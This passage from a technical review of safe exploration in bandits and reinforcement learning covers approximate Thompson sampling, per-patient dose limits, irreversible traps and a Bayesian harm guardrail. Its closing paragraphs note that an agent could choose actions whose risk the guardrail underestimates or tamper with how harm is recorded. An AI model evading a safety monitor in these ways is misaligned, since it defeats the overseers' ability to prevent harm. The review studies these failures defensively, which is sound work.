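For complex models, computing the exact posterior takes too long, so the learner samples from an approximation. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) simulated two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that wrongly favoured the second. Over 100 rounds, regret was higher than with exact Thompson sampling both when the draws had 4.5 times the correct standard deviation and when they had 0.3 times. The learner kept returning to the worse arm when the draws were too wide, and mostly stayed on that arm when they were too narrow.

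They also prove that for any constant bound on the approximation error, however small, some approximations within the bound lead to regret proportional to T. One harmful kind gives a wrong arm a fixed share of the draws in every round, however much data the learner has. Another leaves out the best arm, so the learner never collects the data that would correct its beliefs. This is a worst-case result, and a particular approximation may work well.

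If the error is bounded under a measure that limits the first problem but not the second, occasional forced exploration restores sublinear regret. The learner could play a uniformly random arm with probability 1/t in round t, which adds up to only about 10 forced rounds in the first 10,000. However, a random arm may be unsafe. The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every arm, but under hard enforcement it could explore only the arms it already knows to be safe.

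Phan and colleagues study only regret, but a posterior that is too narrow can also make an action look safer than it is. Suppose the exact posterior for an action's expected cost has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.05, and the limit is 0.3. The probability that the action is unsafe is 16%. If the approximate posterior has the same mean but only 0.3 times the standard deviation, the learner calculates a probability of about 0.04% and plays the action. Safe-LTS avoids this error as long as it computes its confidence region exactly, because it uses that region to check safety, not its posterior sample.

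### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

Nearly all of these guarantees limit an action's expected cost. Suppose a full dose of a drug has an expected cost of 0.25, individual patients' costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 0.3. The dose is safe by the usual definition, but about 31% of patients exceed the limit. More data wouldn't reduce that percentage, since the variation comes from the patients and not from the learner's uncertainty.

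Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the realised cost, meaning the cost that actually occurs. In their model, the reward, the cost and the variation in both all increase with the dose. If the drug's effects are proportional to the dose x, where x = 1 is a full dose, each patient's cost stays within the limit c with probability at least 1 − δ when

x(μ + σ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ c.

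Here μ is the expected cost of a full dose and σ bounds the spread of its noise. With δ = 1%, the square root is about 3.03, so the learner can give at most 0.3/(0.25 + 0.303), or 54% of a full dose. The formula works for any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If the noise were known to be exactly normal, the learner could give up to 62% and still meet the same target.

This target applies to each patient separately. To limit the chance of any violation among 1,000 patients to 1%, the learner could set δ to 0.001%, which lowers the dose to 41%.

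The learner is pessimistic about μ and optimistic about the reward. The regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on δ because the learner competes with a doctor who knows the true parameters but has to obey the same strict limit. The reward that both give up by halving the dose therefore doesn't count as regret.

In experiments with ten limits, the method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13.2% to 23.9% of rounds. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second method had a different goal. The comparison still shows how often an action that is safe on average can have an unsafe result.

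The approach relies on lower doses reducing the variation in costs. If costs had a standard deviation of 0.2 even without the drug, about 7% of untreated patients would exceed the limit, and no dose could meet a 1% target. The approach also handles only one adjustable quantity, such as a dose, and uses optimism instead of Thompson sampling. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave a Bayesian version to future work.

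### Mistakes that the learner can't undo

A bandit learner that makes a mistake can choose from the same actions in the next round, unlike a robot that destroys itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learners in environments where an action can have permanent consequences.

In this setting, Thompson sampling draws a complete description of the environment from the posterior, acts for a while as if that description were correct, then draws again. Earlier work showed that its average performance approaches the best possible from its current position in every environment a computer could simulate. This standard is weak because a learner stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

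Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is dangerous if the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, any event, including the learner's destruction, either happens eventually or stops being regularly available. They call a learner that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable robot in the real world would normally have many ways to do so.

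The proof starts with a learner that has stopped trying some sequence of actions. The learner can't rule out an environment that matches everything it has seen but gives maximum reward forever after one more try. To do well in that environment too, it has to keep trying the sequence. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

The theorem gives no time for the destruction, and it applies only to learners that must do well in every computable environment. A learner under hard enforcement gives up that goal, since it permanently refuses some actions. A learner that weighs the value of information against the expected loss from getting it can also stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5, and a new one has failed so far but might some day start giving a reward of 1. After a failure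 at step 100, the learner is 99% sure that the new action will never succeed. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the learner keeps choosing the familiar action.

Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee outperformed both the mentor and Thompson sampling, and asked for help in about 7% of steps. But its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it could still walk into a trap while acting on what it has learned.

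### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a posterior could support a guardrail for AI systems that blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm. The learner has a list of theories about the world, each giving a probability of harm for every action. The posterior-weighted average of these probabilities could be far too low if the posterior gives the correct theory little weight. The guardrail therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

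To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction q of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Fraction | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.26 | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.05 | 30% |

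The weighted average is about 2.1%. With q = 0.1, the guardrail drops theory 3 and gives an estimate of 2%. With q = 0.03, it keeps all three theories and gives an estimate of 30%. If the highest acceptable risk were 5%, only the guardrail with q = 0.03 would block the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm in every round and for every action, provided that

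q < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof works because data rarely count heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. In that case it stays above q, so the guardrail never drops the true theory.

This safety guarantee for the estimate holds for a fixed truth, even if the learner chooses its own data. But the guardrail still allows some risk in every round. If every action had a 10% probability of harm, the chance of harm within 25 steps would be about 93%.

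The condition on q is hard to meet. The true theory has to be on the list, and nobody knows its prior probability unless the prior assigns all theories equal probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, q has to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for very unlikely theories. The list must also be countable. In a linear bandit with a continuous prior, each exact value of θ has probability zero, so no positive q meets the condition.

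Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit that explodes if a reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The bandit had ten arms and 1,024 possible reward vectors, and each episode lasted at most 25 steps. The agent chose arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards, but didn't use Thompson sampling. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with q close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With q close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious estimate at the values of q that left the agent free to act.

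Another test measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. When q was large, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% true probability of harm, the estimate was usually too low.

Bengio and colleagues don't yet know how to limit excessive caution, or how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. A practical guardrail would also estimate the posterior with a neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. An agent might learn to choose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

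An agent could also interfere with how harm is recorded. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the records become wrong. If q is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until then. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.
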